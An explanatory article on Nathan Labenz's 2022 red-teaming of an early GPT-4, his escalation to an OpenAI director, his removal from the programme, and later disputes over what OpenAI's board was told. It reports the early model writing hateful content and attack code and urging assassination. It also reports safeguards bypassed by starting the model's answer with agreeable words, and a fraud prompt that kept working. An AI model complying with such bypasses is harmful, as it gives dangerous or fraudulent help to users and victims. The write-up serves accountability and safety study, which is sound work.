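# Nathan Labenz's escalation of GPT-4 red-team concerns to OpenAI's board

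## The GPT-4 red team and what Labenz found

In autumn 2022, Nathan Labenz, an American software entrepreneur, tested an unreleased version of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI launched the following March. He concluded that the company did not have the model under control. He took his concern to a member of OpenAI's board, and OpenAI removed him from the testing program. He made this public in November 2023, days after the board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

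Almost everything known about the episode comes from Labenz. He co-founded Waymark, whose software makes video advertisements from written instructions, and ran it until 2022, when he handed the job to a colleague so he could work on AI full time. Waymark was an OpenAI customer and paid a couple of thousand dollars a month for a plan with an account manager and engineering help, Labenz said in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, a March 2023 episode of his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. He thought Waymark was known at OpenAI for giving good feedback. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI emailed Waymark preview access to its next model, Labenz recounts in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*. Labenz thought the OpenAI staff who interviewed him as a customer underrated what they had built. He asked to join a safety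 review, and they invited him to the red team.

A red team is a group of people whom a developer asks to find harmful or unintended behaviour in a system before its release, so that there is time to fix it. The developer decides what to do about the problems the team finds.

The directors of the OpenAI nonprofit controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. They did so in November 2023, and Fortune (2024) quoted Helen Toner, a director until then, referring to "all four of us who fired him". Labenz describes the directors as people picked years earlier to hold this power in reserve, with little or no pay and no shares in the company.

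### Two accounts of the program

Labenz thought poorly of the red team. By his count it had about 30 participants, and only half of them were engaged. Most had little skill at prompting, or wording requests to get the best performance from a model, which mattered far more in 2022 than later. He remembers one tester reporting no improvement over GPT-3, a model from 2020, and he was sure the tester's prompts were to blame. The OpenAI staff who ran the program gave little direction or feedback, and they told testers not to run benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Over two months the testers saw three or four versions of the model. When Labenz asked what conditions the model had to meet before release, the staff said they could not share them. They told him only that release was some way off and that he was not looking at the final version.

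Labenz worked on the model about 80 hours a week, without pay, and for a while wrote roughly half the posts in the testers' channel.

OpenAI describes a larger and more orderly effort. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the launch, reports that more than 50 outside experts took part. OpenAI began recruiting them in August 2022 from fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and healthcare, and ran several rounds of testing as it added safeguards. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) names Labenz among the testers in its acknowledgements, next to a statement that participation does not imply endorsement of OpenAI's plans.

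For the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers a month after GPT-4's launch. She reported that 50 people tested the model over six months, each spending between 10 and 40 hours on it. Most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour.

These figures resolve some of the conflict. Labenz saw only about the first two months of a six-month program, so 30 participants in October 2022 and 50 by the end can both be right. The hours also help explain his complaint about engagement, since someone who gives 10 to 40 hours over several months will look absent to a colleague who works 80 hours a week. The figures don't address his complaint that OpenAI gave its testers little guidance and no idea of what their work was for.

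Many other testers told Murgia that OpenAI had made a rigorous safety assessment. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who looked at cyberattacks on military systems, was surprised at first by how detailed the model's instructions were, but she and other security testers found the answers considerably safer as the months went by. But Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wanted much more robust evaluations before anyone connected such models to the internet. In the month of the launch, Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and democracy, also called for more robust testing in an interview, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center posted as *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* (2023). Murgia lists Labenz among her interviewees but does not quote him. None of the testers she quotes discusses how OpenAI ran the opening weeks, so they neither support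 nor contradict Labenz on that point.

### A model near expert level

Labenz set out to learn how much the model could do and, separately, how far OpenAI had it under control.

For the first of these, he replayed professional consultations he had already had, because he knew how they had ended. He described old problems to the model as if to a doctor, dentist, immigration lawyer or car mechanic, and compared its advice with the advice he had paid for. In one case, a dentist had left an odd lump of material on the back of his tooth years earlier. The model listed what the lump might be and mentioned that dentists harden one such material with ultraviolet light, a detail Labenz had forgotten and not mentioned. It then proposed nearly the same removal procedure that a later dentist had used.

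He got around the ban on benchmarks by typing in questions one at a time. At least twice during those two months, researchers published papers on tasks that language models could not do, and Labenz found that the unreleased model could do them.

Labenz concluded that GPT-4 was better than the average person at most tasks and close to experts on routine ones, where an established right answer exists. It did not make discoveries. For example, it could write code that ordered a chemical synthesis from an automated laboratory but could not find a new cancer drug.

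Labenz's replayed appointments are thin evidence, and he was enthusiastic about GPT-4 from the first night, but the exam results that OpenAI published in March 2023 are consistent with his assessment. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the 10th. The results also show the unevenness he described, with GPT-4 ranking below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site.

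He also tested whether the model could pursue a goal on its own. With the model's help, he wrote a program that let it run code, split a goal into parts and hand each part to a fresh copy of itself. The model used the program correctly almost at once but then made small mistakes. Queen Elizabeth II had just died, and Labenz asked whether she was still alive. The model found the right web pages, searched a headline for one exact phrase, did not find it, and concluded that she was alive. A checking step he had added approved the wrong answer. Failures like this persuaded him that the model was not capable enough to get out of control, whatever its other problems.

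### Controls that did not hold

Much was wrong with the model because of how OpenAI trained it. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. The developer then adjusts it using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict those rankings. The developer uses these predictions as scores and trains the language model to produce answers that score well.

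If raters reward a model only for giving users what they ask for, a thorough answer to a dangerous request scores as well as a thorough answer to a harmless one, and a refusal scores badly in both cases. The model therefore learns to serve any request, and the more capable it is, the better it serves harmful ones. Labenz calls the result "purely helpful". In the Cognitive Revolution episode, he argued that this kind of training may be worse than none, because harmful material is very easy to get from a model trained this way and hard to get from one trained only to predict text.

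A developer has to add something to the score to get refusals. OpenAI says it made two such additions for the version it launched. It told its raters to reward refusals for certain classes of request. It also had a copy of GPT-4 check answers against a written rubric and give an extra reward when the model correctly refused or answered a request.

Labenz inferred from the model's behaviour that the first version the red team received, which OpenAI later called GPT-4-early, had almost no safety training. OpenAI told the testers nothing about its training methods, but its description of GPT-4-early as a version with minimal safety measures fits his inference. He found that the model would write hateful material and code for attacks on computer systems, and would help plan mass violence over a long conversation. When he played an opponent of AI who wanted to slow the field down, the model recommended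 assassination within a few exchanges and then named targets.

This much is not seriously disputed, since OpenAI published comparable examples itself. But Labenz says the model would do anything he asked, whereas OpenAI reports that GPT-4-early also tended to refuse innocent requests. The technical report includes an example in which an early GPT-4 declines to say where to find cheap cigarettes. Either "GPT-4-early" refers to more than one version of the model, or Labenz exaggerated slightly when he said "anything".

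The failure that troubled Labenz more came late in his two months, when the testers received a version labelled as the safety edition. OpenAI told them that it was "expected to refuse" requests in every unsafe category. In the account that 80,000 Hours later broadcast, this version refused the bluntest form of a dangerous question but cooperated fully once Labenz made a simple change, such as starting the model's answer with a few agreeable words. Every simple trick of this kind that he tried worked within minutes. The model was reacting more to certain wordings than to the acts being requested. When Labenz reported this, a member of the program team asked whether he was sure he had the new version and said that the result would not reproduce, so he sent screenshots.

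Labenz kept no failure rates, so his successful attacks show that the safeguards could be broken, but not how often they would fail in ordinary use. The safety version he tested was also unfinished. OpenAI found that GPT-4 at launch was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for disallowed content, but admitted that determined users could still get round the safeguards. Labenz agrees that the launched model was much better, with one exception. During the red team, he had submitted a prompt that told the model to act as a fraudster and extract personal information from a chosen victim. He says the same prompt worked on every later version of GPT-4 until November 2023, when a new version refused it but still accepted a milder wording.

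### For release, against haste with the next model

Labenz told OpenAI that he supported GPT-4's release, though people who retell this story often say he tried to stop it. He thought the good would far outweigh the harm because the model's power was limited. Even with no safeguards, he believed, it might help somebody do something terrible, but not something catastrophic. He still wanted OpenAI to get the model under much better control first, and recommended ten times whatever safety work the company was planning.

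Labenz was worried about GPT-4's successors. OpenAI was producing a new generation about every 18 months, and in two months of close work he had seen a large jump in capability and a safety measure that failed easily. He warned that if the next model improved by as much again and the controls were no stronger, it might be too dangerous to release. He told OpenAI that nothing he had seen in the red team suggested the company was on course to achieve the control it would need.

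The judgement about GPT-4 itself has outside support. OpenAI had the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, do a preliminary check of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and the conclusion was that it probably could not yet. Labenz considers that work better than his own. The warning about GPT-4's successors is harder to assess, because it depends on whether what he saw on the red team was a fair sample of OpenAI's safety work. He could not know, and the program team would not tell him. A year later he thought the sample had been narrow and early, and that OpenAI had been more serious about safety than it had seemed to him.

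### The sources and their dates

Labenz began speaking about the red team within about a day of GPT-4's launch, on an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast that he re-released on The Cognitive Revolution as *GPT4*. A much fuller interview followed on his own show on 28 March 2023. In it he gives the technical findings and his view on release in much the same form as he did later. He doesn't mention a board member or being removed from the program, and says that the program eventually "wound down".

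Labenz disclosed the rest in November 2023, in a thread on X, an essay version of the thread, and an episode of The Cognitive Revolution. He recorded the episode on 21 November, before Altman's future at OpenAI was settled, and released it the next day. The 80,000 Hours podcast interviewed him on 27 November and published the conversation on 22 December, with about an hour of his own episode replayed before the new questions. All of these are Labenz's own account, repeated over a short period, so their consistency does little to corroborate it.

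The March interview is therefore the best check on his account. It shows that he held his technical views eight months before anyone had a reason to connect them with Altman, and that he was prepared to leave out the most awkward part of the story. He explained to 80,000 Hours that the right moment had never come, because telling the story earlier would almost unavoidably have felt like an attack on OpenAI. He had kept quiet in public about the fraud prompt because he did not want to advertise a criminal use of the model, and because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI, which featured Waymark on its website.

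Labenz described the escalation a year after it happened. He names no one else involved, which makes his account hard to confirm or correct, and he concedes that his memory of the board member's words may be a "corrupted" image after so much retelling. OpenAI does not appear to have given its side publicly. Its technical report and system card came out months before his account and cover the red team only in general terms.

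## The decisions he faced, from first warning to removal

Labenz escalated his concerns over the last weeks of his two months of testing, and he was off the red team by about the end of October 2022. His accounts, given between 2023 and 2025, agree on the outline but differ on a few details that affect how one should judge him and OpenAI.

### Questions to the program team

Labenz started with the program team, his only official contacts. After they declined to say what conditions GPT-4 had to meet before release, he asked about the models that would follow it. In the account that 80,000 Hours broadcast, the staff answered that OpenAI had a plan for controlling those models but that they could tell him nothing about it and he should trust them. He said he wanted to know whether the plan was reasonable and whether the company's safety work was keeping pace with the model's abilities, not how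 OpenAI had trained the model or how large it was. The staff, whom he describes as friendly and professional throughout, told him this was outside the scope of the program.

OpenAI had reasons to say little. In his March 2023 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz accepted that the company would guard its trade secrets, and a safety plan can reveal a release date or the abilities that worry a company. The staff he dealt with may also have had orders to collect reports and share nothing, as he came to believe. But he had asked for reassurance, not methods, and someone senior could have offered it in a few sentences, in confidence.

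When nobody did, he told the team they were putting him in an uncomfortable position and that he felt he had to tell someone beyond them. He remembers the reply as "You got to do what you got to do." They didn't forbid it or name anyone he could go to.

Labenz deserves much credit for the warning, because it gave the team a chance to answer him, send him to a manager or order him to keep quiet. But the warning was vague. Labenz says he had not yet decided whether to approach someone inside or outside OpenAI, so the team's indifferent response can hardly count as permission to describe an unreleased model to outsiders.

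He could have asked the team to pass his report upwards, or offered to sign a confidentiality agreement in return for a briefing. He may have tried to reach executives himself. In the March 2023 interview, he said he had sent reports to the program team and to "some broader leadership at OpenAI". His later accounts mention no executive, so he may have been referring discreetly to the board member. If executives had his reports and ignored them, the board was the natural next step. Otherwise, he went straight from the program team to the board.

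### Advice from friends

Labenz next described the model to a few friends in AI safety, choosing those he thought most likely to know OpenAI's real plans or to have a reason for him to calm down. He writes in his essay that they had heard rumours about GPT-4 but no credible summary of what it could do. He gave them the same verdict he had given OpenAI, and they agreed that the gap between the model's abilities and the company's control over it was worrying.

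It is unclear whether he was free to tell them any of this. He gives his fullest answer in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution. In it he interviews Karl Koch, whose nonprofit of the same name supports insiders with concerns about AI companies. OpenAI never asked him to sign a nondisclosure agreement when he joined the red team, which he attributes to sloppiness, though there was some debate about whether he was under an effective one anyway. He may not have broken a contract, but he admits he knew OpenAI did not want him to talk.

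He needed advice because he couldn't tell how alarming his findings were, and the only people who knew more would not discuss them. The question of what to do consumed him, and he caught himself imagining that he would go public and be the hero, with his story in The New Yorker or The New York Times. He thinks he might have gone to the press if he had decided alone, and he believes that would have been a mistake. That belief is convenient for him, but it fits his friends' advice to stay within the chain of command and not "blow it up".

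The difficulty is how much Labenz told his friends. To find out whom to approach, he could have asked in general terms, as a tester who thought a developer's safety work was falling behind, or consulted a lawyer in confidence. But to help him judge whether the gap he saw was serious, his friends needed some idea of what the model could do. They didn't need to know how it compared with published systems on standard tests, though he could have told them because he had, as he puts it, "kind of skirted" the ban on benchmarks.

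He found that ban odd, and OpenAI may have had no strong reason for it. One sensible reason would have been to keep precise figures about an unreleased model from people who might work for, or talk to, OpenAI's competitors. If so, he got round the rule and then did roughly what it was meant to prevent. Getting round the rule also weakened his position with OpenAI, since he was asking the company to trust his discretion.

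### Why the board

The friends told him to go to OpenAI's board. One of them pointed out that it was a nonprofit's board and that this was its job. Others said it included serious people who cared about long-term safety and would hear him out. They put him in touch with one director, whom he has never named.

Koch sorts the ways of raising a concern into internal (telling someone within the organisation), external (telling a regulator) and public (telling everybody). Going to a board is internal under this scheme, and nothing Labenz told a director left the company. OpenAI's directors stood above its chief executive, had a right to know about the model, and owed the company confidentiality. They were also responsible for the nonprofit's mission, which gave them a reason to care about safety even where it cost money.

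Labenz had no good way to raise his concerns outside OpenAI. No rule in 2022 required a developer to report a model like GPT-4 to the government, and he could not think of an official who would have understood the problem. He knew no journalist he trusted to write a good story. He also worried that publicity might draw more money into AI and make things worse.

A company can still reasonably object to such an approach. Labenz was not an employee, and OpenAI had given him a place to send his reports. A director who hears privately from an outsider gets one side of the story, with no manager present to correct it. Boards also decide as a body, and a director with a private source may know things that the others don't. Labenz disclosed nothing improper to the director, but he arguably did to the people outside OpenAI through whom he got the introduction.

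A letter to the whole board, copied to the program team, would have avoided most of these objections. But it would also have let management prepare its answer before any director had looked at the model, which is a fair reason to prefer a private meeting.

### A director who had not used the model

Labenz expected the board member to know GPT-4 about as well as he did. The board member had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was good, but had not used it. Labenz remembers the board member saying, "I'm confident I could get access to it if I wanted to."

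Labenz was astonished, since Waymark had been using the model for two months as an ordinary customer. He recommended that the board member try the model rather than rely on his reports, and investigate why OpenAI's control over its models seemed to be falling behind their abilities. The board member thanked him for coming and promised to look into it.

In his essay, Labenz blames the director for not asking for access to GPT-4 and Altman for not making clear that the model required attention. The director's inaction was partly understandable. GPT-4 was unfinished and had no launch date, and directors of most companies see such a product only in a demonstration, if at all. Some of OpenAI's own staff were unsure how much it mattered. They told Labenz that they had thought earlier models were a big deal, but the public had shown little interest. Still, OpenAI's directors were supposed to judge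 whether the company was developing AI safely, and presenters choose what a demonstration includes. An hour with the early version would have taught the director things that a presentation was unlikely to cover.

Labenz doesn't mention any agreement with the board member about what would happen next. He could have asked the board member to keep his name out of the matter, or to test the safety version before speaking to its developers. Without such an agreement, the obvious way for a director to look into his complaint was to ask the staff he was complaining about.

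### The fellow tester and the fear of a race

Labenz had also consulted another member of the red team, which didn't disclose anything new about the model because that tester had access to it too. But the tester told OpenAI about their conversation and warned that Labenz was considering some kind of escalation.

Labenz later worked out which tester had made the report. He believes the tester feared that if more people knew such powerful systems were possible, the race to build them would speed up. This is his interpretation, and the tester may simply have thought the rules required a report.

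The argument for telling as few people as possible about a far better model is worth considering. Developers hesitate to spend huge sums on a larger model partly because it may turn out no better than the last one. Once they learn that a rival's model is far better, they lose much of that doubt, so they spend more, rush, and do less safety work.

Steven Adler, who led the early work on deploying GPT-4 at OpenAI, describes "a pretty big schism" among the staff in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis* (2025). Some cared mainly about whether people could use GPT-4 to do harm. Others worried that launching it would start a race, even if the model itself was harmless. OpenAI asked a panel of forecasters how different kinds of launch would affect the pace of AI development, and the GPT-4 system card reports that they expected a later, quieter launch to slow it down. Adler thinks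 the launch did give many companies a commercial reason to race. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Labenz for 80,000 Hours, also thought that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had done a lot to raise spending on more capable models.

All of this evidence, however, concerns public launches. Labenz spoke to a handful of people who worried about AI safety, when rumours about GPT-4 were already circulating and dozens of testers had used it. Within weeks, OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. His conversations can have made very little difference by comparison, unless one of his friends worked for a rival and passed on what he said. He describes some of these friends as influential but names none, so outsiders cannot rule that out.

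Labenz also came to doubt the argument for secrecy itself. By August 2023 he thought that once enough data and computing power existed, somebody was bound to find a way to build such models before long, so secrecy could only delay them for a while. He had also noticed at the time that the argument was awkward for someone in his position, since following it meant hiding that things were getting out of hand to keep them from getting further out of hand. Applied strictly, it would prevent any outsider from checking a developer's work.

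Fear of a race was no reason to keep the news from a director, who already knew that the model existed and was not going to build a competing one. If that fear did motivate the fellow tester, it justified at most a complaint about Labenz's friends. By warning about "escalation", the tester went further and invited OpenAI to stop Labenz from reaching its own board.

### The removal and the reason for it

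Soon after the meeting with the board member, the program team asked Labenz to join a video call. They said they had heard that he was talking to people outside OpenAI, that this was inappropriate, and that they were removing him from the red team. He replied that he had consulted a few trusted friends, who had directed him to a board member, and that he had not gone to the media or posted anything online. They told him that was between him and God, but he was done. He urged them to expand the program.

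According to Labenz, the OpenAI team had told the board member not to trust him. The board member then wrote to Labenz, saying that he had been guilty of "indiscretions" and that the board member would handle the matter inside the company from then on. The message ended the exchange, though the board member assured him that they would keep trying to make sure OpenAI acted safely.

By Labenz's account, OpenAI removed him for talking to outsiders, not for approaching its board. It is easy to confuse the two reasons, and Labenz sometimes does so himself. He opens the 2025 episode by saying that OpenAI dismissed him for taking his concerns to the board. Later in the episode, he says that the stated reason was his contact with people outside the company, and that the charge was true.

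If that was the real reason, the removal was ordinary enforcement. A company that gives outsiders access to an unreleased model has to be able to remove those who talk about it, and a tester who had gone straight to the director might have stayed in the program. OpenAI would still deserve some criticism for leaving its terms unclear, giving Labenz no instruction when he said he would tell someone else, and removing one of its most active testers over a first offence.

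It would be much more serious if OpenAI removed Labenz because he had reached the board and used his conversations with friends as the excuse. The company would have punished someone for informing the people whose job was to oversee it. Other testers would have learned to avoid the directors, who would have depended even more on what management chose to show them.

The evidence does not settle whether the board conversation contributed to his removal. The fellow tester's report is enough to explain the removal on its own, and it matches the reason OpenAI gave. But the call came soon after the board conversation, and the tester had reported a coming escalation as well as a breach of confidence.

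Labenz has given two accounts of what he told the program team before going to the board. In 2023 he said he had told them only that he would go to "someone beyond" them. In 2025 he said he had told them he was going to the board, and that they had again declined to comment. If the later account is right, they knew about the plan and let it go ahead, which makes it less likely that they removed him for it. But he gave the 2023 account closer to the events, and in it he brings up the board member on the call as though it were news. Labenz leaves open whether his removal was retaliation and concedes that OpenAI might have removed him anyway for skipping a level.

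In 2025 Labenz added that he had begun helping METR, a testing group then part of the Alignment Research Center, with its work on GPT-4. During his dismissal he asked whether OpenAI would try to prevent that. The staff said they could not control whom METR worked with, but that when they considered renewing its access, they would take into account who its collaborators were and whether they could be trusted. This gave METR a reason to avoid him, and Labenz took it as a threat. But a company that honestly thought him indiscreet would also have wanted to keep him from reaching the model through METR, so the remark fits either explanation.

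Something similar happened in 2024 to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team who had taken security concerns to the board in a memo. OpenAI fired him for leaking information. By his account, the material contained nothing confidential, and the company told him that he would have kept his job if he hadn't written the memo. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, leaves readers to choose between calling this "going outside the chain of command" and calling it a firing for whistleblowing under false pretences. Aschenbrenner's account is again one man's version, and it can't show what OpenAI was thinking in 2022. But it does illustrate that a company that wants to remove people who take a worry to its board can usually find a breach of confidence to cite, because they have often discussed the worry with somebody else first.

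The board member could have checked whether the safety version worked by spending a few minutes with the model, trying the simple tricks Labenz had reported. Whether Labenz had been discreet had no bearing on that. Directors should take a complaint in-house, and they can't discuss a company's affairs with someone it has just dismissed, but neither constraint ruled out this check.

### The decision to wait

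Labenz considered going to a major newspaper or a member of Congress. He decided to pause and think, partly because he had neglected the rest of his life for two months. The board member had promised to investigate, the program team had said more safety work was coming, and he reasoned that he could tell the story later.

He was right that he could speak out later but could not take back a newspaper story. That favours waiting as long as better information is coming and the delay does little harm.

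However, he couldn't easily know what he would lose by waiting, because a warning about a model loses much of its value once the model is out. In November 2022 he was one of the few outsiders who could describe GPT-4, and a public warning might still have changed how OpenAI released it. After the launch, anyone could try it. OpenAI had given him no release date, so he could easily have waited too long without realising it. He had also lost his access, and what he knew went further out of date with every new version. Adler says that OpenAI did not consider GPT-4 ready at that point, but nobody had told Labenz so.

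His decision is largely defensible because his warning was about GPT-4's successors, so it still applied after GPT-4 launched in March 2023. It may even have become easier to believe, since the public could now see how capable these models were. But the launch did not reveal everything he knew. Only he could say publicly that a board member had not used the model two months into testing, and he kept that to himself for a year in which governments were starting to decide how to oversee companies like OpenAI.

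Labenz wrote in 2023 that he had handled everything about as well as he could have. The wait would be easier to defend if he had set a deadline, for instance by deciding to write to the remaining directors if he had heard nothing by the new year. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November with a weaker model and better safeguards than he had seen, which reassured him enough to stay silent. He says he still doesn't know what he would have done without the launch.

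## What the escalation achieved, and its link to Altman's firing

There is no public evidence that Labenz's escalation changed anything OpenAI did. Labenz never learned what came of the board member's promise to investigate. OpenAI's safeguards improved soon afterwards, and he came to think much better of the company, but the improvement probably had little to do with his visit to the board.

### Better safeguards within weeks

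Labenz ran his saved red-team prompts through ChatGPT on the day it was released. Other users were already finding ways around its safeguards, but these took some creativity, whereas the safety version he had tested that autumn had failed against the simplest tricks. According to the account broadcast by 80,000 Hours, he emailed the program team that this was a "major positive update", and they replied that there was a lot more to come.

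OpenAI's choice of model also reassured Labenz. GPT-4 had finished training by August 2022, but ChatGPT ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. He concluded that OpenAI was trying out its safety methods on a less capable system first. He may be right, but Adler recalls that OpenAI did not yet consider GPT-4 ready, which suggests that the company simply had no stronger model to launch.

ChatGPT came out about a month after Labenz's removal, and the program team had already told him that more safety work was coming. His screenshots may have helped the developers close specific gaps, but he had sent them as part of routine testing, so OpenAI would have received them even if he had never approached a director. The directors seem to have had no part in the launch. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Toner as saying that the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter.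 If so, the board can't have insisted on a weaker model or stronger safeguards for that product. It might have pressed for safer models in general, but no director is known to have said so.

The fraud prompt is the only one of Labenz's reports that can be traced to an outcome. He had submitted it in the format OpenAI asked for, and it was not subtle, since it included a warning that the model might go to jail if the victim grew suspicious. Each time OpenAI updated GPT-4 in 2023, he ran the prompt again and emailed the company to say that it still worked. OpenAI thanked him each time but did not partly fix the problem until November. He also asked whether the company could detect large-scale attempts at such fraud, and got no answer.

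In his essay, Labenz writes that OpenAI could have fixed this at modest cost, though he can imagine a decent argument for leaving it. By late 2023, anyone could download models that had no safeguards and would do the same thing. Blocking his exact wording also protected few people, since a milder version still worked. But OpenAI did little for a year about a specific fault he had repeatedly reported, which makes it harder to assume it acted on his much vaguer warning about future models.

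### The case for telling testers more

OpenAI did concede something about its treatment of testers. After ChatGPT's launch, Labenz wrote to the program team again and urged them to stop keeping testers so uninformed. A tester may see an early model help plan a murder and then see its safeguards fail. If the developer won't say whether it has a plan, the tester can't tell whether the product is unfinished or the company is reckless. Labenz argued that some testers would eventually assume the worst and do something far more drastic than consult a few experts, and that OpenAI could easily reduce this risk by telling testers more about its plans.

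Labenz says OpenAI replied that it had learned a lot from the first round and would do some things differently. He doesn't say which things, and the reply may have been just a courtesy. He also says his conversations with the team improved after he was out of the program, because they could see that he wasn't trying to hurt them or become famous.

Labenz's behaviour partly supports the argument. He had considered going to the press, and he calmed down once he could see from ChatGPT some of what the staff had declined to tell him. But briefing testers also gives them more to leak, and a tester who hears the plan and finds it inadequate may become more alarmed. The argument is strongest for information that reveals little, such as which safety tests a model must pass before release.

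### How far the alarm was mistaken

In August 2023, Labenz wrote to Wiblin that he found it hard to imagine a much better "game board" for the arrival of human-level AI, because the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all took the dangers seriously. Altman had said publicly that January that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". Labenz had also learned that researchers at Microsoft were studying GPT-4's abilities in depth, and he wrote that he probably wouldn't have worked nearly as hard on the red team if he had known.

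In July, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI much more capable than people. The company promised the team 20% of its computing power. OpenAI and other developers also made commitments to the White House that included independent audits of their models before release. Labenz had recommended such audits in his red-team report, but the commitments are poor evidence of his influence because several companies made them together.

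Labenz came to see OpenAI's safety effort as serious, after first thinking it might be negligent, though he did not know whether it would be enough. He had been wrong to suspect that the company had no promising methods, but he could not have known this in October 2022 because nobody at OpenAI would tell him. But the failures he found in the safety version were real, and he never withdrew his main warning. He told Wiblin in November 2023 that models were still gaining abilities faster than developers were learning to control them, and that OpenAI should reconsider its single-minded pursuit of AI that outperforms people at most work.

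Some of what reassured Labenz did not last. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into its planned four years. Hetzner reports that Jan Leike, the team's co-head, had just left, saying that management had no intention of giving the team the resources it had promised. Wiblin had also counted OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in the company's favour. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI broke up the team at the end of July 2026, which OpenAI denies. Labenz had good reason to trust that ChatGPT's safeguards were better, because he had tested them himself, but much less reason to rely on OpenAI's four-year promise in its first year.

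### Why he spoke in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave no examples. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, and within days Altman was back and three people had left the board.

Labenz published his story in the middle of this. People were now trying to understand the board, and he had met one of its members, so his story no longer had to look like an attack on OpenAI. He thought that with so much else going on, it would not take all the attention. He also wanted to reach OpenAI's own staff, who he suspected did not know such things had been happening, and he trusted that in the circumstances the company would not hold it against him. The timing also suited him because he had a podcast and the technology press was looking for inside accounts. The title of his essay asks whether he got Altman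 fired, and his answer is "I don't think so".

Labenz thought that his escalation had at most "planted a seed", and he doubted that he was the only person to have raised such a concern. He did claim to have indirectly seen one instance of the problem the board described. He thought somebody should have told the director he met that GPT-4 was important enough to demand their time. He inferred that nobody had, because he was very confident that the director would otherwise have tried it.

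One meeting is weak evidence for this. Nobody seems to have been hiding GPT-4 from the director, who expected to get access on request and may not have asked. Labenz doesn't report anything the director said about Altman's briefings, so he was guessing at what Altman had left out. Altman may have said little because he, like some of his staff, did not yet know how much the model would matter. Labenz partly allows for these explanations, since he blames the director as well as Altman and thinks Altman probably wasn't lying outright.

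### What the board was told about GPT-4

Better evidence came later from people who had worked with Altman. In May 2024 Toner said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied. She said that he always had an innocent explanation, but that the four directors who fired him eventually could no longer believe what he told them.

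In 2025, Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published a detailed account based on dozens of interviews. Mowshowitz summarizes its main findings in *OpenAI #12*. Several concern a safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review new uses of OpenAI's models. According to another summary of Hagey's work, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. In 2023, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said a new version, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review. The head lawyer denied saying so.

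Some of this has since come up in court. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that the trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. In a recorded deposition, Murati said that what Altman told her about the lawyers was untrue, according to TechYes (2026). Toner testified that she was used to the company not informing the board, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. She also said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, 2026). That would fit both Labenz's alarm in 2022 and his relief a year later.

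These witnesses are not neutral. Toner voted to fire Altman, and Murati supplied much of the evidence against him. Mowshowitz infers that Murati was also a main source for Hagey. If so, both versions of the story about the lawyers may come from her, though she gave the second under oath. But the claims are specific, and the one about the three enhancements could be checked against the safety board's records.

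If Hagey's examples are accurate, the directors were missing important information about GPT-4 at around the time Labenz met one of them. That supports his general suspicion more strongly than his own evidence does. It doesn't confirm his reading of the meeting, because in Hagey's examples Altman said something false or failed to report that someone had bypassed a safety review, while the director Labenz met knew that GPT-4 existed and had not used it.

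### Trust, not a dispute over safety

Almost everyone involved has said the board did not fire Altman over a particular disagreement about safety. Wiblin warned his listeners about this before playing Labenz's story. OpenAI's chief operating officer attributed the firing to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Emmett Shear, the board's choice for interim chief executive, also said there had been no specific dispute about safety. Toner rejected the popular theory that a technical advance had frightened the directors. Murati testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She had complained that he told different people opposite things, according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

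The events that led directly to the firing also had little to do with Labenz's complaint. In *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Al-Sibai retells Hagey's account that a director learned by chance in summer 2023 that something was odd about OpenAI's Startup Fund, and that the board eventually discovered Altman personally owned it. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, then advised Toner to talk to Murati, and he and Murati both sent the other directors files of evidence. Altman had also told Sutskever that another director, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner off the board because of a paper Toner had written, but McCauley hadn't said that. Mowshowitz considers that lie sufficient grounds for dismissal, and blames Altman's allies for much of the talk that the firing was about AI safety.

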